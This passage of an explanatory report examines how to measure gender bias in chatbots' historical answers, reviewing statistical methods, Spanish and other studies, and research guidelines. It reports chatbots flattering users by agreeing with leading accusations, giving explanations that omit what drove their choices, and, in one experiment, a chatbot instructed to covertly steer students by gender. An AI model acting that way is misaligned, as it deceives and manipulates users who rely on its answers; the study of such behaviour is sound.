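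Some of the 14 answers in which only Model A named a woman may be wrong, for example by listing Mary Katherine Goddard among the signers. The test would still count these errors in Model A's favour. Using question 3 of the coding sheet as the outcome avoids this problem because it counts only women on the baseline list.

The test can't reach significance at the 0.05 level unless at least six pairs differ. If five pairs differ and all five favour Model A, the exact *p*-value is 2 × (1/2)<sup>5</sup>, or 0.0625. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025), which compares Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o mini, gives no *p*-value when fewer than five pairs differ. A missing or large *p*-value in such a small study is not evidence that the models are equally good.

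### How well the judges agree

Before comparing the models, the researcher should check that the two judges coded the answers the same way. In the invented example, the judges recorded whether each of 80 answers, 40 from each model, named a woman.

| | Second judge: yes | Second judge: no |
|---|---|---|
| **First judge: yes** | 34 | 6 |
| **First judge: no** | 4 | 36 |

They agree on 70 of the 80 answers, or 87.5%. But two judges who tossed coins would also agree on about half the answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each judge says yes:

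κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The first judge says yes to 40 of the 80 answers (50%) and the second to 38 (47.5%). If their answers were unrelated, both would say yes to 0.5 × 0.475, or 23.75%, and both would say no to 0.5 × 0.525, or 26.25%. Chance agreement is the sum, 50%, so kappa is:

κ = (0.875 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.75

The judges achieved three quarters of the agreement possible beyond chance, which most researchers would consider good. Their ten disagreements were also fairly balanced, with six in one direction and four in the other. If all ten had gone the same way, one judge would probably have been using a looser definition of naming a woman. After discussion, the judges accepted four of the ten disputed answers as naming a woman. Added to the 34 they had already agreed named a woman, this makes 38, which matches the 24 for Model A plus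 the 14 for Model B.

The correction matters most for rare features. Suppose two judges each find four answers out of 80 that describe a woman's looks, with no overlap between their picks. They agree on the other 72 answers, or 90%, but chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so kappa is about −0.05. The judges agree that most answers don't describe looks, but they show no shared standard for identifying the ones that do.

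A high kappa doesn't prove that the judges are right. Two people who both think "charming" is a neutral way to describe Madame Roland's political work will agree with each other and both miss the stereotype. Using judges with different backgrounds reduces this risk, and recording the exact words on the coding sheet lets readers reach a different judgment.

### Four ways to get a false result

The most serious danger is choosing prompts because they gave a striking result. Suppose a researcher gives 40 prompts to two copies of a model that names a woman on half its runs. On average, the first copy alone will name a woman on ten prompts, and the second alone will do so on another ten. If the researcher publishes only the first ten, the score is ten to zero and the exact test gives a *p*-value of 0.002, although the models are identical.

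This can happen without any intention to mislead. A teacher who sees an all-male list on compar:IA may well build a lesson, and then a study, around that prompt. The pair of answers is a good reason to start the study, but it shouldn't be part of the data. The teacher should write new prompts before seeing any answers to them, and report the results for all of them.

Testing many outcomes has a similar effect. The coding sheet has eight questions. If a researcher tests each one at the 0.05 level and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm can reach 1 − 0.95<sup>8</sup>, or 34%. The simplest remedy is to name one main outcome in advance and call the rest exploratory. Another is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. *Signs of Struggle* (2025), a paper on detecting distorted thinking in texts, compares three methods in pairs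 and lowers its threshold to 0.05 / 3, or 0.0167. The invented result of 0.031 would not pass that threshold or the threshold of 0.006 for eight outcomes.

The Bonferroni correction becomes very strict when there are hundreds of tests. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) makes 408 comparisons, about 20 of which could have p-values below 0.05 by chance alone. It uses the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. That correction suits a broad search for patterns. For a single claim about Models A and B, one outcome chosen in advance is easier to understand and check.

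Companies also change their models without announcing it. If the researcher runs Model A in March and Model B in June, an update in between could explain a difference in their answers. Alternating the two models prompt by prompt on the same days prevents this. Repeating a few of the first prompts at the end may reveal a change during the study, though only a large one would stand out from the usual variation between runs.

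Web search and memory can alter answers even when the model stays the same. A chatbot that searches the web may find an article on forgotten women of the Revolution and add three names that it wouldn't have produced without searching. If the other chatbot has no search, the comparison partly measures the effect of search. A researcher who wants to know what pupils see might reasonably leave search on for both, but should save the pages that each chatbot cites.

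Some chatbots carry information from one chat to another, so earlier questions can affect the answers even in a new chat. This is a particular problem for people who study gender bias. Someone who has spent a week asking a chatbot about Olympe de Gouges may find her in every list, while pupils don't. Temporary chats, which Bolzoni and Capraro used, or a fresh account with memory turned off are safer. A programming interface, through which software sends prompts to a model, also gives the researcher more control over the settings, but its answers may differ from those in the app that pupils use.

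### The Spanish LOVELACE project

The LOVELACE project, which ran from December 2023 to December 2024, set out to develop a method for evaluating gender bias in chatbots. Spain's Instituto de las Mujeres, a public body for women's equality, funded and published it. Carrillo Murcia, Vicente Ripoll and colleagues (2025) describe three studies in *Desarrollo de métodos de evaluación del sesgo de género en los chatbots*. All three used Spanish prompts and models now long out of date.

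| Part of the protocol | Teaching cases | Short texts | Virtual patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o | GPT-4o and Mistral Large | GPT-4o and Mistral Large |
| Baseline | None stated | Half women, half men | Symptoms known to differ by sex |
| Prompts | 16 | 10, each with 4 instructions | 4, each with 3 instructions |
| Runs per prompt | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Judges' agreement | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
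| Analysis | Frequencies | Percentages and a word-based score | Counts of symptoms |

In the first study, GPT-4o wrote cases about traffic accidents and conflicts at work for university courses. The prompts asked for each person's sex and age but were meant to let the model choose the sex. The team opened a separate chat for each prompt and coded details such as name, occupation, driving style and emotional reaction, much like the coding sheet above. All 17 cases involved one woman and one man, and in the five accidents with an aggressive or negligent driver, that driver was always the man.

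The team didn't run significance tests because the sample was so small. If GPT-4o had assigned the bad driving by coin toss, all five drivers would still have been the same sex 6% of the time. The pattern is suggestive, but the study would have needed more cases to establish it.

The wording of a prompt can also give the chatbot a gender cue. In all four work conflicts between a superior and a subordinate, the superior was a woman, and Carrillo Murcia and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot doesn't simply reflect society. But one of the prompts printed in the report uses the feminine form *supervisora* for the superior. The word agrees with the feminine noun *parte* ("party"), so the team probably didn't intend it as a cue, but GPT-4o may have treated it as one. A second person checking every prompt for gender cues before the first run would catch this.

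GPT-4o also reviewed its own cases for bias. It flagged some because the woman had less work experience than the man, which could suggest that women are generally less experienced. Across all the work conflicts, however, the women averaged 12.3 years of experience and the men 8.0. Finding the direction of a model's bias therefore requires a count over all the texts, since a judge who reads them one at a time can only find faults in individual texts.

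The second study, also published in English as *Detecting and Reducing Gender Bias in Spanish Texts* (Carrillo, Fernández and colleagues, 2024), comes closest to the protocol because it put the same prompts to two models repeatedly. Each prompt asked for 100 words about a person, such as someone who puts out fires, works as a nurse or drives aggressively. The models received each prompt either alone or with one of three instructions: avoid gender bias, treat women and men equally, or use traditional roles.

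2 models × 10 prompts × 4 instructions × 10 runs = 800 texts

The table shows the percentage of main characters who were women, separately for the five situations that people traditionally associate with men and the five they associate with women.

| Situations and model | No instruction | Avoid bias | Treat equally | Traditional roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men's, Mistral | 28 | 50 | 57 | 32 |
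| Men's, ChatGPT | 38 | 74 | 79 | 76 |
| Men's, both models | 33 | 62 | 68 | 54 |
| Women's, Mistral | 76 | 50 | 59 | 60 |
| Women's, ChatGPT | 92 | 90 | 91 | 90 |
| Women's, both models | 84 | 70 | 75 | 75 |

Without an instruction, both models followed the traditional pattern. The figures show why researchers shouldn't pool results from different models. In the men's situations, the request for traditional roles gives the most balanced combined result, 54%. Carrillo and colleagues rightly call this misleading, because it averages too few women from Mistral with too many from ChatGPT.

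The researchers conclude that ChatGPT has strong internal filters that override the user's instructions. Their results support only part of this. In the men's situations, each of the three instructions roughly doubled the share of women in ChatGPT's answers, from 38% to between 74% and 79%, so the instructions had an effect, though not the intended one. Perhaps any mention of gender made the model write about women more often. They had no access to the filters and couldn't test either explanation.

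The study's way of counting characters makes some results hard to interpret. A text that doesn't reveal the main character's gender counts as half a woman and half a man, so a score of 50% can mean five women and five men, or ten characters whose gender isn't revealed. Mistral scored a seemingly perfect 50% for both aggressive and careful drivers under the first three conditions, but when the prompt asked for traditional roles, none of the drivers were women. If the earlier texts had avoided gender, the 50% would be little evidence of whom the model imagines driving. A separate category for "unclear" would show whether they had.

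Carrillo and colleagues also conclude that the chatbots are significantly less biased than the human texts they learned from. The study includes no human texts for comparison, so it can't establish this, though it may be true. Because the team deliberately chose subjects likely to bring out gender bias, the percentages don't show how often it appears in ordinary use.

In the third study, the models played patients describing a heart attack or spondyloarthritis, an inflammatory disease of the spine and joints, to a health professional. The prompt said whether the patient was a woman or a man, so this was a test with counterfactual pairs, with medical knowledge as the baseline. Without further instructions, none of the 40 women had a set of symptoms the team considered typical of women. When the prompt added that some diseases cause different symptoms in women and men, 10 of Mistral's 20 women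 had such a set of symptoms, but only 1 of ChatGPT's 20 did.

A second measure seems to contradict this, but it counted symptoms only in women. Every woman with a heart attack mentioned shortness of breath, jaw pain or both, which the team had selected as more common in women. The men in the printed examples mention these symptoms too. The models apparently gave both sexes nearly the same long list, so without a count for men, the measure couldn't show whether the models treated them differently. For the same reason, the coding sheet for historical answers asks about men's families and looks as well as women's.

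The report gives Mistral's model as "Mistral-large-latest", a name that can refer to a newer version after each update. The English paper adds the dated name, mistral-large-2402, which identifies the version the team tested. Carrillo Murcia and colleagues acknowledge that their results are a snapshot and recommend following models over time.

The project also planned a blind evaluation comparing texts by people with texts by chatbots. This would have hidden whether a person or a machine wrote each text, but not which of two chatbots wrote it. The team ran only a small pilot, and the report gives no results from it. The evaluation protocol also rests mainly on pilot tests, not on a formal, standardised document. The team offers the 800 short texts on request, so other researchers could remove the models' names and have two judges recode the texts.

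## What the findings mean for research with chatbots

Most people who use a chatbot for research ask a question once, read the answer and get on with their work, without running 40 prompts or recruiting two judges. If the answer leaves out Olympe de Gouges or describes Madame Roland only as a wife, the fault can end up in an essay, a reading list or a dataset.

Such use is now close to universal among students. The *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (2026) by HEPI, a British higher education think tank, found that 95% of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates use AI in at least one way, and 94% use generative AI to help with assessed work. According to The Decoder's *95% of UK students now use AI*, 61% have AI explain concepts for such work and 49% have it summarise articles. In 2024, only 66% used AI at all.

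Researchers use AI tools less, but the number who use them is growing fast. Aiken et al. (2026) cite a worldwide survey in which 58% of researchers used AI tools in their work in 2025, up from 37% a year earlier. Only 27% thought they had adequate training. In a survey by the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2025), 25.9% of researchers used AI tools at least daily and 22.2% never did. That survey asked about AI in general, so its figures include programs other than chatbots. None of these figures measures how many people ask chatbots about history.

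### How bias enters five kinds of research task

An omission probably does the most harm in a first overview of a subject. Suppose a student who knows little about the French Revolution asks for its main figures, then looks up the people in the answer. If Pauline Léon isn't among them, the student won't search for her. A stereotype can also narrow what a student looks up, because one who first reads about Madame Roland as a charming hostess may never look for her political writing. Newcomers also can't easily notice either fault. In the interviews for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, most chatbot users could judge an answer's accuracy when they knew the subject, and others relied on outside checks.

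When a chatbot is used to search for people or sources, a living scholar it omits can lose a citation or an invitation. In *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025) asked models to recommend physicists. The models mostly named real scientists, but they were less accurate when the question specified a field, a period or a career stage. They also reproduced the predominance of men in physics and favoured highly cited people. Models sometimes make names up. *Remembering Unequally* (2025), which studied whether models can list scholars' co-authors, includes a reply that gave five names as an example of what a "hypothetical search" might find, then told the user to verify them.

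*Who Gets Cited?* isolates the effect of an author's gender on which sources a model chooses. Four models, all now old, read the title and abstract of an article and picked the most relevant references from a pool of 20 to 48. Invented names replaced the real ones, so the same reference appeared sometimes under women's names and sometimes under men's. When each gender in turn was the minority in the pool, GPT-4o selected men's papers at a rate about 9% higher than women's (calculated from the paper's figures). The two Claude models tended to favour whichever gender was in the majority. With equal numbers of women and men, no model showed a significant difference.

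Summaries are easier to check, because they can be compared with the original text. The comparison would show if a summary left out a chapter's description of the women's march on Versailles, or kept the sentence about Madame Roland's marriage and cut the one about her letter to the king. But people often ask for a summary so that they don't have to read the original, and then nobody compares the two. No published study seems to have measured gender bias in chatbots' summaries of history.

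Drafting with a chatbot carries a different risk, because its wording can end up in a text that someone else signs. An author who asks for a paragraph on Charlotte Corday and gets "the beautiful Charlotte Corday" may leave the adjective in without noticing it.

In coding, a researcher has a model sort many texts into categories. Suppose a historian gives it 2,000 petitions from the Revolution to label as "political" or "domestic". If the model labels a demand for cheaper bread as domestic when women signed it and political when men did, the data will reflect a stereotype. If it treats every unsigned petition as a man's, the study will undercount petitions by women. Readers of the study see only percentages, so they can't spot the errors.

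The historian can test for this by swapping the names on a sample of petitions and checking whether the labels change. If the analysis doesn't need the names, removing them is simpler. Instructing the chatbot to avoid bias seems to help less. In *Who Gets Cited?*, telling two of the models not to favour men or the majority gender reduced the bias only modestly, and sometimes made the preference for a female majority stronger.

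### Whether a chatbot's bias passes into students' writing

*Contaminated Collaboration*, a paper from June 2026, tests the risk in drafting through an experiment with 123 students at an English-medium university. Each student read a biography of an invented undergraduate and wrote that person a career plan of at least 200 words. Each of the four biographies had a female and a male version, which differed only in the name and pronouns.

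The researchers randomly assigned students to write without AI, with a neutral chatbot or with a biased one. Both chatbots ran on Llama 3.3 70B, but a system prompt told the biased one to steer women and men towards jobs associated with their own gender without acknowledging it. The students worked in a laboratory without access to other AI tools, and those with a chatbot had to send it at least three messages. They wrote the final text themselves and learned only afterwards that the study was about gender.

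A program measured the share of sentences in each essay that were agentic, meaning that they showed initiative or achievement. The agentic gap is the average share in essays about men minus the average share in essays about women. The effect size, Cohen's *d*, expresses that gap in standard deviations. The researchers also recorded how often students recommended a stereotyped job, meaning one in which more than 60% of American workers share the gender of the person in the biography.

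| Help with writing | Agentic share, men | Agentic share, women | Gap | Effect size | Stereotyped job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.750 | 0.632 | 0.117 | 0.66 | 45% |
| Neutral chatbot | 0.676 | 0.644 | 0.032 | 0.22 | 39% |
| Biased chatbot | 0.723 | 0.481 | 0.242 | 1.51 | 71% |

An effect size of 1.51 is very large. The biased chatbot mainly influenced the essays about women, which were significantly less agentic than those in either of the other groups. The essays about men didn't differ significantly among the three groups.

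Two of the paper's claims need qualifying. The researchers write that the gap with the biased chatbot was significantly larger than in both other groups. It was clearly larger than with the neutral chatbot, but the evidence that it was larger than with no AI is weaker. The difference between those two gaps (0.242 and 0.117) has a *p*-value of about 0.09, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations. The researchers also describe students with the biased chatbot as nearly four times more likely to recommend a stereotyped job than students with the neutral one, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The percentages were 71% and 39%, so students with the biased chatbot were 1.8 times as likely to recommend one.

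Students who wrote without AI also produced stereotypes. The researchers suggest that a well-configured chatbot may reduce them, but the evidence is weak. The gap was smaller with the neutral chatbot mostly because essays about men were less agentic, and the difference between 39% and 45% could easily be due to chance.

None of the 42 students with the biased chatbot reported anything unusual about its suggestions. They rated its influence on their recommendation at 3.50 out of 5, slightly below the 3.71 that the other chatbot's users gave. This isn't surprising, because each student saw only one biography. A student who read advice for a woman could not know what the chatbot would have said about a man with the same record.

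The experiment shows that a strong bias in a chatbot can pass into people's writing. It doesn't show how often ordinary chatbots have this effect, because the researchers deliberately prompted the model to be biased. On its own, the model wrote essays with a gap of 0.343 under the biased prompt and 0.019 under the neutral one. The paper also cites an earlier German-language experiment in which neither the writing assistant nor the students' texts showed measurable bias.

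### Should researchers avoid chatbots for historical overviews?

Someone might conclude from the evidence on omission that researchers shouldn't rely on chatbots for historical overviews. That conclusion needs several premises:

1. Chatbots' overviews often leave out women whom a sound baseline includes.
2. Researchers who start from such an overview are unlikely to notice.
3. Other starting points, such as textbooks and encyclopedias, leave out fewer women.
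4. Researchers can't easily repair the overview.
5. Researchers therefore shouldn't rely on chatbots for historical overviews.

The first premise has only indirect support, from older models' answers about great leaders and Olympic events. Nobody seems to have checked current models' overviews against lists drawn up by historians. The second premise has stronger support, because people in an experiment by Gehlbach and colleagues felt well informed after reading half an article.

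The third premise is the most doubtful, because textbooks and encyclopedias omit women too, as older histories of the Revolution and the Wikipedia rankings show. Scholars' own reading lists are not a safe alternative either. *Who Gets Cited?* reviews a large body of research showing that women's publications are cited less than men's, whereas the models' recommendations in *Who Gets Recommended?* roughly matched the gender make-up of the field.

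This reply weakens the case for preferring a textbook, but it doesn't make the chatbot's overview more complete. The reply would be stronger if someone had checked a textbook chapter, an encyclopedia article and a set of chatbot answers against the same baseline. Textbooks also have the practical advantage that their text stays the same, so a reviewer can point out a gap and the author can fill it in the next edition, whereas two students who ask a chatbot the same question may get answers that omit different things.

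One objection to the fourth premise is that a user can ask a follow-up question, such as "Which women played an important part?" The Olympic test supports this objection, because models were about as accurate on women's events as on men's when the question specified the gender. *Whose Name Comes Up?* (Espín-Noboa and Méndez, 2026), a later study in the series on recommending physicists, had a less favourable result. The researchers asked 22 models for 100 leading physicists and added various conditions. Asking only for women caused the largest fall in factual accuracy, which is the share of names that match a real author in the records of the American Physical Society. Asking for equal numbers of women and men made the lists more diverse but less accurate. Accuracy remained high when the researchers asked only for men.

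The measure may exaggerate the problem. It counts a real physicist who never published in the society's journals as an error, and a request for 100 women in a field with few women forces a model to go far beyond the famous names. A request for five women of the Revolution is much easier to answer. Still, anyone who asks for more women has to check that the women named existed and did what the answer claims.

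Espín-Noboa and Méndez also report that the women-only lists had the lowest gender parity, which sounds odd until one looks at the formula:

parity = 1 − ½ × Σ |*p* − *q*|

Here *p* is a gender's share of the list, *q* is its share of the reference population, and the formula adds up the differences for all genders. If 30% of the population are women, an all-male list scores 0.7 and an all-female list scores 0.3. The all-female list's low score results from the request, not from a fault in the model, and a researcher who wants to find forgotten women has a good reason to accept it.

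Many chatbots now give sources, which readers can check. A link next to Robespierre's name helps a reader verify what the answer says about him, but no link leads to the people the answer leaves out. Espín-Noboa and Méndez compared two Gemini models with and without web search. Search kept accuracy high and sometimes raised it slightly, but made the lists less diverse in gender. The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) add that a chatbot may invent citations, or cite a real paper and summarise it wrongly.

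The argument is sound if "rely" means treating a chatbot's overview as evidence of who mattered in the Revolution. The first two premises are enough to support that conclusion, even if textbooks are no better. But the argument doesn't rule out using the overview as a list of names to look up, as long as the researcher also searches elsewhere for people it omits.

### Which remedies work

Asking a second model is quick, but it may change the balance of women and men very little. Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, the next study in the series, asked 43 models to recommend scholars in six disciplines. They varied the language, the country, the field, the career stage and the number of names:

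2,160 prompts × 10 runs × 43 models = 928,800 queries

The researchers estimated that the choice of model explained about 4% of the variation in gender parity and the number of names requested about 16%. Roughly three quarters remained unexplained, including variation between runs of the same prompt. The models tested are no longer the latest, and the study covers living scholars, not historical figures.

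Two models' lists can have the same share of women but name different women, so asking a second model can turn up more names. But models share many errors, so it is still worth looking for women when both models list only men.

Asking for a longer list is another easy remedy. In the same study, requests for ten names scored about 0.20 higher on gender parity than requests for one. Much of this gain is arithmetic, because a single name can't match a population that contains both women and men. However, the score for whether the recommended scholars worked in the requested field fell by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues conclude that models can produce long lists of plausible scholars but struggle to keep to the request.

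Asking explicitly for women brings up names that were missing, but it may also bring in stereotypes. For *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, researchers had an early version of ChatGPT write 40 stories each about a person, a man, a woman and a non-binary person in situations such as buying a car or applying for jobs. The stories that specified a gender were richer than those about "a person" but also more stereotyped. Men's goals centred on careers and leadership, and one man's story praised "his role as a provider". Women's stories stressed growth and emotions. A safer follow-up question about the Revolution would be who organised the march on Versailles, founded political clubs or wrote pamphlets, since the answers can then include women because of what they did.

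Naming both genders in French, as in *acteurs et actrices*, is a sensible default given the results of Ducel, Sato and colleagues, and it takes only a few extra words.

Checking against scholarship takes the most time, but it is the only one of these remedies that provides a baseline from outside the chatbots. A researcher can go through the indexes of a recent general history and a specialist book on women in the Revolution, mark the women who get substantial discussion, and see which ones the chatbot left out. The researcher can also use these books to judge whether the women the chatbot did name belong in its answer. For a quick overview, checking the indexes alone will reveal the largest gaps.

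### Why a chatbot's confession is not evidence

A user who notices an all-male list may ask the chatbot whether it is sexist. The chatbot may apologise, say that it undervalues women because men wrote most of its training data, and promise to do better. This reply is not inside information about the chatbot, which generates it in the same way as the list, token by token from a conversation that now includes the suggestion of sexism.

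Chatbots also tend to agree with their users. The Commission's guidelines call this sycophantic behaviour and warn that models may adapt their answers to the user's apparent beliefs. A chatbot asked "You left the women out because you're sexist, aren't you?" may say yes because the question suggests that answer.

Models' explanations also don't reliably identify what influenced their choices. In *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026), researchers had models choose between physicians and give reasons. Women's names and names typical of several ethnic minorities had an advantage of one to three percentage points over those of White men. Being listed first also helped. The stated reasons never mentioned either effect. If gender can affect a choice without appearing in the explanation, a mention of gender isn't proof that it affected the choice.

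A researcher can test a chatbot's confession of gender bias by opening a new chat, pasting in a list that includes women, and accusing the chatbot of adding them for political reasons. If it admits to that too, it is probably just agreeing with the accusation. A denial is equally weak evidence, since a company can train its chatbot to reject such charges. The original confession may still be true, but to show that, the researcher would have to count names over many runs, just as they would without a confession.

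### An assignment on forgotten Chinese women

History teachers can use a chatbot's faults as material. Shu Wan, in *Finding Forgotten Chinese Women*, describes a mid-term assignment from an introductory course on Asian history at the University at Buffalo, first used in the summer of 2023. It takes one to two weeks:

1. Students choose a prominent woman and read a scholarly book that discusses her. The options include Wu Zetian, who ruled as emperor in the Tang period, and Song Qingling, a twentieth-century political leader.
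2. They ask ChatGPT about her, for example "Who is Song Qingling?", and compare the answer with the book.
3. They ask about a man with whom the assignment pairs her. For Song, he is her husband Sun Yat-sen, the founder of the Chinese republic.
4. They write an essay of 400 to 500 words on how the two kinds of source describe the woman and the man.
5. They hand in the essay together with ChatGPT's answers.

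When Wan tried this, ChatGPT presented Song mainly as Sun's wife, but its answer about Sun rarely mentioned the marriage. The book, by the historian Louise Edwards, treats Song as an important feminist. ChatGPT's answers show the stereotype of relation, and the assignment gives students two good ways to detect it. They can compare the answer about a woman with a source outside the chatbot and with the answer about a man. Discussing the answers in a group, as in Les Duels de l'IA, could also help.

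The assignment is weaker as a test of bias. Before they begin, students read in the instructions that ChatGPT is prejudiced, and the sample outline for the Song essay already contains the conclusion. Students who find nothing wrong may feel that they have failed. The assignment also requires only one run of each question. Sun's political career gives a chatbot far more to mention than his marriage does, so part of the difference between the two answers may reflect Sun's and Song's positions rather than their gender. Because students supply the woman's name, they can find stereotypes but cannot tell whether the chatbot would have left her out.

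Wan reports that most students recognised the limits of ChatGPT for studying history, but gives no figures. To make the exercise more open, a teacher could let students conclude that an answer is fair and have the class pool its runs. Students could also begin with a question that names nobody, such as "Who shaped modern China?", and check whether Song appears at all. ChatGPT has changed a lot since 2023, so a new class may get quite different answers.

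### What the European Commission asks of researchers

The Commission's living guidelines are not legally binding. Under the third version, from May 2026, researchers remain responsible for whatever they produce with AI. They should be aware of bias in the training data and of chatbots' tendency to agree with users, and check every reference and summary.

On disclosure, the guidelines distinguish substantial use from basic help with editing. Substantial uses could include reviewing the literature, identifying gaps in research, forming hypotheses and interpreting data. Using a chatbot's overview to decide which revolutionaries a study covers would probably count as substantial, but having a chatbot correct the grammar would not. Under the guidelines, researchers should name the tools they used substantially and, where AI meaningfully shaped the results, explain this in the methods section.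 The guidelines also suggest giving the tool's version and the date, and sharing prompts and answers where relevant.

Researchers should also consider that the same prompt can produce different answers. They should discuss the tool's limitations, including possible biases, and what they did to reduce them. The guidelines leave the method to the researcher. For a study of the Revolution, a useful note would give the exact prompt, the number of runs, the histories used as a baseline and the women the researcher added after checking. Readers could then judge the omissions for themselves, which they can't do from a general warning that "AI may be biased".

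The guidelines cite research in which texts got lower quality scores when their writers disclosed help from AI, and recommend that research organisations make sure people can disclose such help without being penalised.
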